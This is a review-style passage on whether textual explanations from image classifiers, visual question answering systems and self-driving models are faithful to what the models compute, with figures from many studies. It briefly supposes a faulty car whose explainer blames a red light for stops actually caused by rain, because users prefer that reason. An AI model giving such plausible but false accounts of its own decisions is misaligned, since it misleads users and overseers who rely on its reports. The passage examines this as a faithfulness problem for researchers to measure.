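In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) tried to keep invented features out of the explanations. They conceded that the earlier explainer might learn to mention whatever is common in a species "without even looking at the image". They kept that explainer but had it write 100 candidate sentences for each photograph, then added a network, the phrase-critic, to choose among them.

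A simple program first cuts each candidate sentence into phrases such as "red beak" and "black face". An existing network, trained on other pictures, finds the region that best fits each phrase and scores the match. These scores are not comparable, because a bird's belly has vaguer edges than its eye and may score lower even when the match is correct. The phrase-critic therefore combines all the phrases, regions and scores into a single score for the sentence.

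To train it, the researchers made ten false sentences for each image by swapping attributes, so that a "yellow belly" became a "yellow beak" or a "red head" became a "black head". If *S<sub>p</sub>* is the critic's score for a true sentence and *S<sub>n</sub>* its score for a false one, the loss is

$$\max(0,\;S_n-S_p+1),$$

which reaches zero once the true sentence is ahead by at least one point. The system then discards clumsy candidates and prints the one with the highest score.

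For 2,000 photographs, the researchers asked online workers whether each phrase matched the picture. The critic raised the share of sentences with no wrong phrase from 52.10% to 61.97%, so nearly four in ten still contained an error. (The paper's text gives 51.49% and 59.67%, slightly lower than its table.) The share of correct phrases rose only from 76.64% to 77.96%, so the critic mostly concentrated the errors in fewer sentences, or chose sentences with fewer phrases that could be wrong. In one failure, a bird with a black beak was holding a red fruit, and the system reported a red beak. The system also draws a box around the region for each phrase, so a user could at least see how the mistake happened.

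The critic can also produce reasons against a label. To explain why a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant, the system lists features from its explanation of a similar-looking cormorant, picks the one that fits the auklet's photograph worst and reports that the bird "does not have a long flat bill". Vedantam and colleagues had already argued that a good reason depends on the alternative. A long beak sets a hummingbird apart from most birds, but not from another long-beaked hummingbird. They collected sentences written to distinguish one species from a similar one. When they made the 2016 explainer avoid words that fit the similar species equally well, its CIDEr score on these sentences rose from 20.36 to 21.52.

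In 2018, Hendricks and colleagues called their negative reasons counterfactual explanations, but they didn't test whether the classifier's prediction would change if the auklet had a long flat bill. The whole system has the same gap, because the phrase-critic compares the text with the picture without using the classifier. It can remove a mention of a red belly that isn't in the picture, but it can't determine whether the classifier used the bird's red eye. The researchers describe their aim as rationalization, and removing such errors is an improvement by that standard.

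A test of use has to involve the classifier. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, count a visual feature *q* as evidence for class *c* only if removing it lowers the classifier's score for that class by more than a set threshold. The drop is

$$\Delta_q(x)=z_c(x)-z_c(x^{\setminus q}),$$

where *z<sub>c</sub>* is the score and *x*<sup>∖*q*</sup> is the same image without the feature. If the grebe's score stays the same when someone paints over the red eye, the eye was visible but was not evidence in this sense.

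Even this kind of test needs a baseline. Wojciechowski and colleagues had people cover the parts of an image that an explanation mentioned, up to half of the image's area. The classifier's label changed in 88% of cases when the explanations came from their own system, which builds its text from the classifier's influential units. But it also changed in 50% of cases when they came from an ordinary captioning system that used no information from the classifier. Covering the things a person would mention often removes the object itself, so the bird explainer might have done fairly well on this test without being faithful.

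Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, test phrases inside the classifier. They use a network that matches text with images to estimate which direction in the classifier's activations corresponds to a phrase, then measure how a small step in that direction affects the score for the predicted class. In one example, a classifier had mistaken a photograph of a jay for a little blue heron. A step towards "wetland habitat" raised the heron score at a rate of 0.0589, while a step towards "bird in motion" lowered it slightly, at a rate of 0.009. The result is believable because most of the heron pictures in the training data show wetlands. It still depends on the matching network's estimate of each direction, and the method will always do well on this measure because it uses the same measure to choose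 phrases. "Wetland habitat" is also the kind of phrase that Reed and colleagues had told their workers to leave out.

### Reading the classifier's layers

Barratt (2017), in *InterpNET*, tried to tie the explanations more closely to the classifier by using more of its layers. Barratt trained a small new classifier on the same 8,192 activations for each bird photograph, then passed the values from all its layers, including its input and final probabilities, to the text generator. Errors in the explanations could not alter the classifier, so generating them did not reduce its accuracy. With two hidden layers, the METEOR score reached 37.9, compared with 29.2 for the full model of 2016. InterpNET also outscored a version that received only the image features, and Barratt took this as substantial evidence that the activations contain the network's reasoning.

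The other scores make a different reading plausible. The version that received only the image features scored 32.2, although a very similar version had scored 27.7 in 2016, so part of the improvement on the earlier system must come from differences in training or scoring. A version that received only the classifier's 200 final probabilities, one for each species, scored 35.0. It beat the version with the image features even though it had no other information about the photograph. Barratt suspects that it memorised the best sentence for each species, much as the label-only version did in 2016.

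Reading the inner layers as well added another 2.9 points, so they help to predict what people wrote. It also lets the explainer distinguish between classifiers with identical outputs, which it could not do from the image and label alone. But the text generator still learned from the same descriptions. Barratt presents them as identifying what distinguishes each class, although the workers who wrote them were never told the class and knew nothing about the classifier.

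## Questions about images: reasons collected for the purpose

Park and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the bird explainer, asked people who knew the correct answer to write a reason for it. They built two datasets this way and used them to train the Pointing and Justification model, which answers a question about a photograph, writes a reason and highlights a region of the image as evidence.

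### Reasons for the correct answer

The first dataset, VQA-X, draws on Visual Question Answering (VQA), a collection of about 200,000 photographs with three questions each. Many of those questions leave little to explain. Someone who says a banana is yellow, for example, can hardly give a reason beyond how it looks. Park and colleagues therefore favoured questions that, by existing estimates, a person must be at least nine years old to answer. They also included pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers.

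For VQA-X, workers saw a photograph, a question and the correct answer, and wrote a clause to follow the word "because". One question was whether the people in a picture could arrest someone. The answer was yes, and the worker's reason was that they were Vancouver police, as a banner on their motorcycles showed. VQA-X contains 41,817 such explanations for 32,886 question-answer pairs.

The second dataset, ACT-X, has three explanations for each of 18,030 photographs of people doing 397 activities. Workers completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because", with the correct activity filled in. They had to use at least ten words and avoid naming the activity. An older description of one photograph mentions a man in a pink shirt near a ball. A worker explaining how they could tell he was juggling wrote that "he has two balls in his hands while two are in the air".

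Unlike the bird descriptions, these sentences give reasons. But people wrote them to explain why the answer is right, without seeing any model's output.

### From the answer to the sentence

In the answering model, an image network computes activations *x<sub>i</sub>* for each region of the image grid, and an LSTM turns the question into a vector *q*. The model multiplies each *x<sub>i</sub>* by *q*, entry by entry, and uses the products to compute an attention map. It then combines the attention-weighted sum of the regions with *q* again and scores the 3,000 most common answers. ACT-X has no questions, so the model replaces *q* with a vector of ones and chooses among the 397 activities.

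The explainer converts the predicted answer into a vector of 300 numbers, the answer embedding *a*. It combines *a* with the answering model's products of image and question to compute a second attention map, with weights *β<sub>i</sub>*. This is the "pointing" in the model's name. The explainer then forms

$$s=\Big(W\sum_i \beta_i x_i+b\Big)\odot(W'q+b')\odot a ,$$

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry and the *W*s and *b*s are learned weights. A second LSTM receives *s* and writes the reason.

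In this formula, the explainer receives some of the answering model's early features and its final answer, but not the attention weights the model assigned to image regions in between. The explainer would therefore write the same sentence for two answering models that had the same early features and gave the same answer, even if they weighted different regions.

VQA-X is much smaller than the dataset of questions it comes from, so Park and colleagues first trained the answering model on the larger dataset. While the explainer learned from VQA-X, they either froze the answering model's weights or let them keep changing (fine-tuning). For ACT-X, they trained the two parts jointly from the start.

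### Training on descriptions or on reasons

To test whether collecting reasons had helped, Park and colleagues also trained the same system on ordinary descriptions of the photographs. For 1,000 test items from each dataset, three people compared each generated sentence with a human reason, without being told which was which. They rated 45.1% of the VQA-X sentences and 38.2% of the ACT-X sentences from the system trained on reasons at least as good as the human ones, compared with 34.5% and 22.9% for the system trained on descriptions. The bird explainer, retrained on descriptions of the activities, scored 17.4% on ACT-X.

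The attention map helped too. Without it, a system trained on reasons scored 40.1% on VQA-X but only 21.4% on ACT-X, where it did slightly worse than the system trained on descriptions. So the case for collecting reasons is fairly good, though on ACT-X the reasons seem to have helped only together with the map.

The system had answered all these items correctly, which probably raised its score. In *Attentive Explanations*, the 2016 version of the work, judges rated a random sample of 250 images from each dataset, and only 26.4% of the ACT-X sentences did as well as the human ones. The overlap scores on ACT-X are identical in the two versions, so the explainer was apparently the same. The rise to 38.2% more likely came from leaving out the photographs that the system got wrong, though the different judges may account for part of it.

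The 2016 version also reports that 29.7% of the sentences generated for VQA-X were copied exactly from the training data, compared with 0.66% for ACT-X. The researchers suspect this happened because VQA-X had only one explanation per training question. A copied reason can still be a good one, and a judge who sees one sentence at a time cannot notice the copying.

### Two attention maps

Both parts of the system compute an attention map, and a user could look at either. Park and colleagues asked people to mark the regions that best justified the correct answer, then ranked the grid squares by weight in each map and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The explainer's map matched the human markings more closely than the answering model's did, with correlations of 0.34 against 0.22 on VQA-X and 0.39 against 0.01 on ACT-X.

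Park and colleagues credit the written reasons, which trained the explainer's map but not the answering model's. It may also have helped that the explainer computes its map after receiving the answer, which the people who marked the regions also had. The answering model has to weight the regions before it has an answer.

Someone who wants to check an answer against the photograph is better served by the explainer's map, which is more likely to highlight what a person would count as evidence. An engineer should want the other one. On ACT-X, the answering model's weights had almost nothing to do with where people saw the evidence, and by a second measure they were further from the human markings than an even spread over the whole image. That is a warning that the model may be recognising activities from something unexpected. The explainer's map, neatly placed over the lawnmower, would hide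 it. (Attention weights are disputed evidence of what a network relies on, so the engineer would have to follow up with edits to the image.)

*Attentive Explanations* makes much the same distinction. It recommends the answering model's map for debugging and the explainer's map for evidence that people will agree with. It shows both maps and reports a correlation of 0.46 between them on the questions, which the researchers call high. The 2018 system presents only the explainer's map as its explanation.

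Fine-tuning complicates the choice because it can change the map that the engineer wants to inspect. The 2016 researchers also compared their maps with the regions that other people had uncovered in blurred photographs to answer questions. Fine-tuning on the written reasons raised the answering model's correlation with those regions from 0.14 to 0.28, although its agreement with the VQA-X markings hardly changed. Fine-tuning had changed how the model weighted the image, so an explanation of the fine-tuned model may not explain the original.

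### Guessing whether a hidden answer was right

Park and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people tell when the system is wrong. Participants saw the photograph, the question, the correct answer and the system's explanation, but not the system's answer, and had to guess whether that answer was correct. The system had answered correctly for half of the items.

| What participants received | VQA-X | ACT-X |
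|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Explanation from the system trained on descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation from the system without the second attention map | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Explanation from the full system | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The full system's explanations raised accuracy by 12.5 points on VQA-X and 29 points on ACT-X. Park and colleagues present these large gains as evidence that explanations help people diagnose an AI system.

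The explainer had received the hidden answer, so its reasons could reveal that answer to participants. In an example from *Attentive Explanations*, the question was "Should we stop?" and the correct answer was yes. The system answered no, with the reason "Because the light is green". A participant who knows the correct answer and reads this reason can tell that the system said no, and was therefore wrong, without understanding how the system works. Participants who saw the hidden answer itself could have scored close to 100% by comparing it with the correct one.

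This is label leakage, and it could account for the whole improvement. Suppose the wording gives away the system's answer for a share *q* of the items, which participants then judge correctly. On the remaining items, suppose they do no better than people without an explanation. For VQA-X,

$$q+0.575\,(1-q)=0.70,$$

so *q* is about 0.29. For ACT-X it is about 0.60. Both shares are believable, given that a network could recover the label from nearly all the human reasons in *e-SNLI*. The rule against naming the activity would not have prevented it. For a photograph of manual labour that the system had labelled "power yoga", the explainer wrote of a yoga mat and a yoga pose.

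Further evidence comes from the system trained on descriptions, which had never learned from a reason but still gave participants 9 of the 12.5 points on VQA-X and 21 of the 29 on ACT-X. It too had received the predicted answer, and a text generator given the answer "vacuuming" tends to describe a vacuum cleaner.

Leakage may not be the only explanation, because a map that highlights an odd region could also have made participants suspicious. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have shown everyone the system's answer and asked them to predict something it does not reveal, such as the system's output for an edited photograph.

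The 2016 researchers took the traffic-light example as a sign that the system had mistaken a red light for a green one. They may be right, but an explainer that has learned what people usually write when the answer is "no" could produce the same sentence whatever had gone wrong. The paired photographs also don't show how much the explainer relies on the answer, because the answer changes along with the picture. For example, when the question is whether the water is calm, the explainer mentions waves and foam in one picture and a reflection of the sun in the other.

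Park and colleagues report further evidence that the text follows the system's answer. When the explainer received predicted answers instead of correct ones, its sentences resembled the human reasons less, as one would expect if it wrote reasons for the wrong answers it was given. The CIDEr score fell from 58.7 to 22.0 on ACT-X but only from 73.4 to 71.3 on VQA-X, which is much weaker evidence.

### When readers see the answer

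Unlike these participants, ordinary users see the system's answer without knowing the correct one, so an explanation helps them only if it is less convincing when the answer is wrong.

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested the Pointing and Justification model and two newer systems. They gave the systems some of the photographs in greyscale and chose items that each system answered correctly when the photograph was in colour and incorrectly when it was in greyscale. The 160 participants always saw the colour version and did not know that the systems had received some photographs in greyscale. Half of the participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the explanations. The researchers expected the explanations to reveal that the systems could not see colour.

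Explanations raised the ratings of every ability. For the greyscale items, the Pointing and Justification model's rating for recognising colours rose from 1.71 to 2.25 on a five-point scale, and its rating for overall competence rose from 1.60 to 1.88. Both ratings were still low, as they should be when participants can see the photograph and every answer is wrong. But the explanations made a system without colour information seem better at recognising colours. One reason is that explainers can guess colours from context. Given a greyscale photograph, one of the newer systems wrote that the trees were green. An automatic comparison with the human reasons did not reveal the defect either, since the score was 0.71 in colour and 0.70 in greyscale.

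More recent studies use large language models, whose explanations people may find more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, assigned 25 people to each type of explanation. Each person saw eight science and mathematics problems from a hard entrance exam, half with wrong AI answers, and was paid for every correct judgment. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right for 75% of the cars.

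| Study | Right answers accepted, without and with explanation | Wrong answers accepted, without and with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 67.2%, 78.2% | 78.2%, 82.8% |
| Palod and colleagues | 60.4%, 74.0% | 54.2%, 58.0% |
| Mishra and colleagues | 69.9%, 74.6% | 60.0%, 62.3% |

(The participants in the first study accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

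In all three studies, people who received explanations accepted more correct answers and more wrong ones. The increases for wrong answers were smaller, and two of them are weak evidence on their own. Palod and colleagues had about 100 judgments per group, so their increase amounts to about four judgments, and Mishra and colleagues' increase was not statistically significant. Still, none of the studies found that an ordinary explanation made readers more likely to reject a wrong answer.

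Explanations can improve people's decisions even so. If the AI is right a share *p* of the time, and explanations raise acceptance by *r* points for right answers and *w* points for wrong ones, readers' accuracy changes by

$$p\,r-(1-p)\,w .$$

For the used cars this is 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 2.9 points, and Mishra and colleagues did find a significant improvement. They warn against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Anyone who agrees more often with a system that is usually right will make better decisions. If the system were right half the time, the same shifts would produce a gain of 1.2 points.

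In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 participants to predict whether students would pass a class or whether people earned more than a certain amount, with the help of predictions from GPT-4o. Written explanations led participants to follow GPT-4o's predictions more often but did not make their answers more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Neutral explanations raised reliance most, so making the wording less persuasive would not have solved the problem.

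Palod and colleagues' study is the closest to explainers, because one model (DeepSeek R1) answered the problems and another (DeepSeek V3) wrote the explanations. Participants said that V3's explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning R1 wrote before answering. R1's reasoning is not a reliable record of its computation, but V3 took no part in producing the answers. So people's sense that they understand a system is poor evidence that an explainer describes it accurately.

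Some changes to the explanation helped. When Palod and colleagues had the second model argue both for and against the answer, participants accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers, fewer than with no explanation, and 67.7% of the right ones. In the study by Kim and colleagues, links to sources without an explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction. One such explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so readers cannot count on finding one.

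Another approach is to have a program check the explanation. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge a model's answers to questions about photographs they could not see, as a blind user might have to. The researchers computed two scores for each explanation. For the first, GPT-4o turned the explanation into yes-or-no questions and checked them against the photograph. For the second, a program removed any words that named a possible answer, to prevent label leakage, and measured how strongly the remaining text supported the model's answer over the alternatives.

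On one set of questions, adding the product of the two scores to the explanation raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 points and reduced the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. Neither score uses the answering model's internal state. The scores help a reader decide whether the answer is right, which is what most users need, but they don't show how the model arrived at it. The checking also relies on more neural networks that nobody can interpret. He and colleagues tested that dependence for the first score by replacing GPT-4o with two smaller models as the checker, and the score separated right answers from wrong ones about as well.

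## Driving: tying the explainer to what the controller looks at

The explainer for questions about images had its own attention map, which could highlight evidence that the answering model had barely used. In their 2018 work on self-driving vehicles, Kim and colleagues tried to prevent this by tying the explainer's map to that of the model it explains. That model is a controller rather than a classifier, and it outputs the car's acceleration and change of course at each time step. The problem is the same, because nobody can tell from the controller's weights why it braked.

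### Two ways to share attention

The controller receives the last four frames from a dashboard camera, along with the car's speed and navigation data. It computes an attention map over a 12-by-20 grid of regions and bases its outputs on the weighted sum of those regions. Kim and colleagues trained it to reproduce human drivers' actions, then froze it. Next they trained an LSTM to write what the car is doing and why, such as "the car is driving forward" and "because traffic is moving freely". The LSTM also receives the acceleration and change of course that the controller predicted.

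With strong alignment, the explainer has no attention map over the image. It receives the controller's weighted sums, so a pedestrian in a region with a weight near zero hardly affects the text. With weak alignment, the explainer computes its own map and pays a penalty for departing from the controller's. If the controller gives region *i* the weight *α<sub>i</sub><sup>c</sup>* and the explainer gives it *α<sub>i</sub><sup>j</sup>*, the penalty for one frame is

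$$\lambda_a\sum_i \alpha_i^c\,\big(\log\alpha_i^c-\log\alpha_i^j\big).$$

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two maps are identical. Suppose there are only three regions, containing a traffic light, the car ahead and the pavement, and the controller gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An explainer with weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 has a divergence of

$$0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.2}+0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.7}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.1}\approx 0.63 .$$

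If the explainer shifts its weights to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence drops to about 0.03. Kim and colleagues set *λ<sub>a</sub>* to 10, so the penalty falls from 6.3 to 0.3. Only the explainer's map can change, because the controller is frozen.

A third version of the explainer has its own attention map, with no penalty for differing from the controller's. Kim and colleagues call its sentences rationalizations, and they call the sentences from the two aligned versions introspective explanations.

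Alignment does give the explainer information that could distinguish two controllers with the same outputs. If one brakes at a junction because of the light and the other because of the car ahead, their attention maps will probably differ, so their explanations can too. In one published example, the controller's map highlighted the vehicle in front. The aligned explainers wrote that the car in front was moving slowly, while the unaligned one didn't mention the vehicle and wrote "because it's turning to the right".

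But the two models may attend to the same region and use it differently. If a region contains both a red light and a stopped car, the controller could respond to the car while the explainer writes about the light. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a highlighted region may have no causal effect on the controller, and that an earlier method for filtering out such regions removed about 60% of the highlighted pixels. They left that filtering for future work. The map also covers only the camera image, so it can't show when the controller relied on the speed or navigation data.

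### Reasons from imagined driving instructors

To collect explanation labels, Kim and colleagues showed dashcam videos to online workers familiar with US driving rules and asked them to imagine being a driving instructor. The workers marked when each action began and ended. They wrote what the driver was doing in one box ("The car is moving into the left lane") and why in another ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping"). The resulting dataset, BDD-X, has 6,984 videos of about 40 seconds each, with more than 26,000 actions.

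The workers who wrote these reasons had to guess why a human driver acted. The explainer, however, is supposed to explain what a network predicted from the same video, and the network may have predicted a different action. Kim and colleagues concede that nobody could have written down the controller's own reasons.

One can also guess many of the reasons from the action alone. For 165 clips, two workers had described the action in identical words, and their reasons scored 200.72 against each other on CIDEr. When Kim and colleagues replaced one reason in each pair with a reason for the same action in a different video, the score was still 136.72. An explainer that receives the predicted acceleration can therefore come fairly close to the human text by writing that the light is red whenever the car slows down.

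### A two-point lead

Kim and colleagues also varied the controller by adding a penalty, with weight *λ<sub>c</sub>*, for spreading attention over many regions, because an attention map with a few bright spots is easier to read. The table gives the CIDEr scores of the generated reasons and the share that human judges rated correct.

| Version | *λ<sub>c</sub>* | CIDEr | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
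| No alignment | 0 | 61.99 | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 0 | 62.24 | not judged |
| Strong alignment | 10 | 63.36 | not judged |
| Strong alignment | 100 | 66.09 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 0 | 64.19 | not judged |
| Weak alignment | 10 | 68.56 | not judged |
| Weak alignment | 100 | 69.52 | 66.0% |

Aligned explainers get higher overlap scores, but part of the advantage comes from making the controller's attention sparser. When *λ<sub>c</sub>* is 0 for all the models compared, strong alignment adds 0.25 points and weak alignment adds 2.20. The larger gains appear only with the sparser controllers, where *λ<sub>c</sub>* is 10 or 100, and Kim and colleagues report no unaligned explainer at either setting.

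Sparser controllers also drive less accurately. At a *λ<sub>c</sub>* of 100, the average error in acceleration rose from 2.29 m/s² without the penalty to 2.68, and the error in course rose from 6.06 to 6.17 degrees. At a *λ<sub>c</sub>* of 1,000, the error in acceleration reached 5.02 m/s². The best-scoring explanations therefore came from a controller that Kim and colleagues had made slightly less accurate in order to explain it.

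In the human evaluation, three judges rated the reasons for 250 clips, and a reason counted as correct if at least two judges accepted it. Weak alignment beat no alignment by two points, or five clips (165 against 160). If each version had been judged on its own random sample of 250 clips, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.3 points. Using the same clips for every version can make the comparison more precise, but not precise enough here to tell the two versions apart reliably. Even in the best case for weak alignment, where the verdicts differed on only five clips and all five favored it, the result would be as likely by chance as five coin tosses all landing the same way, which happens one time in 16.

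Strong alignment, which ties the text most closely to the controller, did worst. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller also gives weight to places where there could be a stop sign, and that this may confuse the explainer. If so, following the controller more closely made the text less convincing to people, so a less convincing explainer might be more faithful.

Neither evaluation could detect that. CIDEr compares the text with what the workers wrote, and the judges decided whether a reason fitted a video in which a person was driving. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical faulty car that stops whenever it rains, with an explainer that attributes the stop to a red light because users prefer that reason. If the video showed a red light, the false explanation would score well on both evaluations. Aligned attention would not rule it out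 either, since rain may be visible in the same region as the light. To catch the error, someone would have to edit out the rain or the light and see whether the controller still stopped.

### Reasons written before the action

Later developers changed both the labels and the design. The self-driving company Wayve trained its LINGO-1 model on commentary from the drivers, according to Freethink's *Self-driving cars can now tell passengers what they’re thinking*. Observers no longer have to guess the driver's reasons, but the model still learns from a person's reasons rather than the network's.

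Many driving systems from 2025 and 2026 have no separate explainer. A single vision-language-action model writes about the scene and plans a path for the next few seconds. NVIDIA presents the text from its Alpamayo models, such as "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones", as an explanation of the driving decision. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that in some of these systems the path does not explicitly depend on the text. In others, the model writes the text first and uses it to plan the path, so the text could be a cause of what the car does. Researchers can test this by changing the text and checking whether the path changes.

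Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained several versions of a driving model on about 50,000 scenes. GPT-4.1 wrote the reference reasons after being given the path that the human driver had taken, so these labels too are justifications of a known answer. The version that wrote reasons got a planning score of 92.56 out of 100. A version without reasons scored 92.58, and one with neither reasons nor camera images scored 92.92. The models depended mostly on the car's speed, recent path and navigation goal, which they received as text. Without this information, the version with reasons and images scored only 54.56. (The 2018 controller also received speed and navigation data, outside the reach of its attention map.)

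Song and colleagues then replaced the decision in the model's own reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The score was almost unchanged at 92.39. In another test, they mirrored the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre switched direction, but in every output they inspected, the text still justified the original direction.

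A planning score can stay the same although individual paths change. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, therefore measured the paths themselves in four released models. They edited each model's text, let it plan again and calculated how far the path had shifted on average. Any change of wording might shift the path a little, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase. For scale, they also blanked out the cameras. These are the average shifts in metres:

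| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its content. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning, but rewriting the decision had less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, and Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasons and actions weak. ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes.

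That standard may be a little harsh, because driving blind is a drastic change, while replacing "nudge left" with "nudge right" need not move a car very far. One might also want a car to rely on its cameras over an inserted false sentence, but to the extent that it does, the sentence doesn't determine the path.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model went in the direction it had stated when nothing was edited. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes, Alpamayo-1.5 in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121. The two Alpamayo results are no better than chance. This may be partly due to the measure, which is based on which side the path ends on, since a car that nudges left on a road bending right can still end up on the right. One would still expect the "left" paths to end further left overall than the "right" ones, but for Alpamayo-1.5 the medians were one centimetre apart.

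AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 rank in opposite order on the two tests. AutoVLA's path usually matches its text, but rewriting the text has little effect on the path. A likely reason is that both follow the driving instruction the model receives. Agreement between a stated reason and an action is therefore poor evidence that the reason causes the action.

Changing the scene instead of the text gives mixed results. When Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model's explanation gave as the reason, the new text no longer mentioned it, so the text depends on the images. The new path sometimes failed to match the new text, but they don't report how often. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that driving models changed their decisions about equally often when researchers masked an object that should matter and when they masked one that should not, whereas people changed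 theirs only when the object mattered.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The models' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated (−0.1) with the accuracy of their planned paths. This compares models with one another, so it doesn't show whether the text influences the path within any of them. Chembu and colleagues also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons, and its path stayed the same, but they tested only one scene. The 0.64-metre average from Manalu and colleagues is better evidence, and it suggests that the text has some influence on the path.

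Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tried to train models to be more consistent. They built a critic, another neural network, to check whether the description fits the scene, the reason fits the description, and the decision and path fit the reason. A planner whose reward included the critic's score passed every check in 61.4% of test scenes, compared with 43.4% for a planner rewarded only for accurate paths. Its average path error was slightly larger, at 4.32 metres against 4.17. Google's Gemini model supplied both the critic's training labels and the verdicts on the test scenes, so the planner may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini accepts. However, Gemini agreed with most human annotators on 87–95% of a sample.

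Like the attention penalty of 2018, this reward encourages agreement but doesn't establish where the text comes from. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a planner could write a perfectly consistent explanation and still compute its path some other way. They also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their planner's text and path both responded appropriately in 7.6% of these scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. According to PC Format's *NVIDIA udostępnia Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), NVIDIA has since opened a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, to commercial use, but none of these tests covers it.

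Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional built CW-Net, which explains its decisions without free text. Its final decision stage receives only scores for named concepts, such as "Close to Cyclist", and the car displays those concepts as its reasons. Motional calls the explanations causally faithful, in contrast to natural-language explanations that may be inaccurate. The claim is reasonable for the last step, because the decision cannot bypass the concepts. But someone still has to check that the "Close to Cyclist" score responds to cyclists and not to something that often appears near them. According to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept, tried in a limited number of scenarios and with one type of planner.

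## Sentence pairs: reasons collected at scale, and explanations that contradict each other

CW-Net's decisions have to pass through named concepts. Camburu and colleagues had tried something similar with whole sentences in 2018. One version of their *e-SNLI* system chose its label only from a written explanation.

Each *e-SNLI* pair has a premise followed by a hypothesis. A pair gets the label "neutral" if the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. In one pair, the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The worker who explained this pair wrote that holding a stick implies using one's hands.

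### Collecting the reasons

The pairs come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains about 570,000 of them. Its makers used image captions as premises and asked online workers to write a hypothesis for each label. The workers often used "nobody" or "sleeping" in contradictions and "friends" in neutral hypotheses, so a network given only the hypothesis can get 67% of the labels right.

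Camburu and colleagues showed new workers each pair with its correct label. The workers first highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, then wrote a reason using at least half of those words. They also had to use other words, since they were supposed to explain how the highlighted ones are connected. For a contradiction, they had to highlight at least one word in each sentence. They were allowed to highlight words only in the hypothesis of a neutral pair, to keep them from confusing the two sentences.

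Many workers fell back on formulas such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which fits every neutral pair and explains none of them. A program compared all the explanations with a list of these formulas, and workers rewrote the 11% that came too close. In a sample of 1,000, the final error rate was 9.62%, with part marks for incomplete reasons. Entailment was the hardest label to explain, with an error rate of 19.55%, partly because workers often gave one reason where several were needed. (The rates for the three labels average about 12%, so the sample probably contained relatively few entailment pairs.)

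Camburu and colleagues hoped that explanations would be harder than labels to produce from the workers' habits. To check, they trained one network to write explanations from the hypothesis alone and another to predict labels from it. On the first 100 test pairs, the networks got 6.83 explanations and 66 labels right. Random guessing gets a third of the labels right and almost no explanations, so the researchers overstate the difference when they call explanations roughly ten times harder to produce this way. It is fairer to compare these networks with the system that read both sentences, which got 80 labels and about 28 explanations right. The networks that read only the hypothesis got more than four fifths as many labels right, but only about a quarter as many explanations.

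A correct explanation usually requires the premise, but the classifier may have chosen the label without using it. Suppose the classifier outputs "contradiction" only because the hypothesis contains "sleeping". The text generator, which has features from both sentences, could still correctly write that nobody can sleep and play football at once. That explanation would accurately describe how the sentences conflict, but it wouldn't be the reason the classifier chose the label.

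### Label first or explanation first

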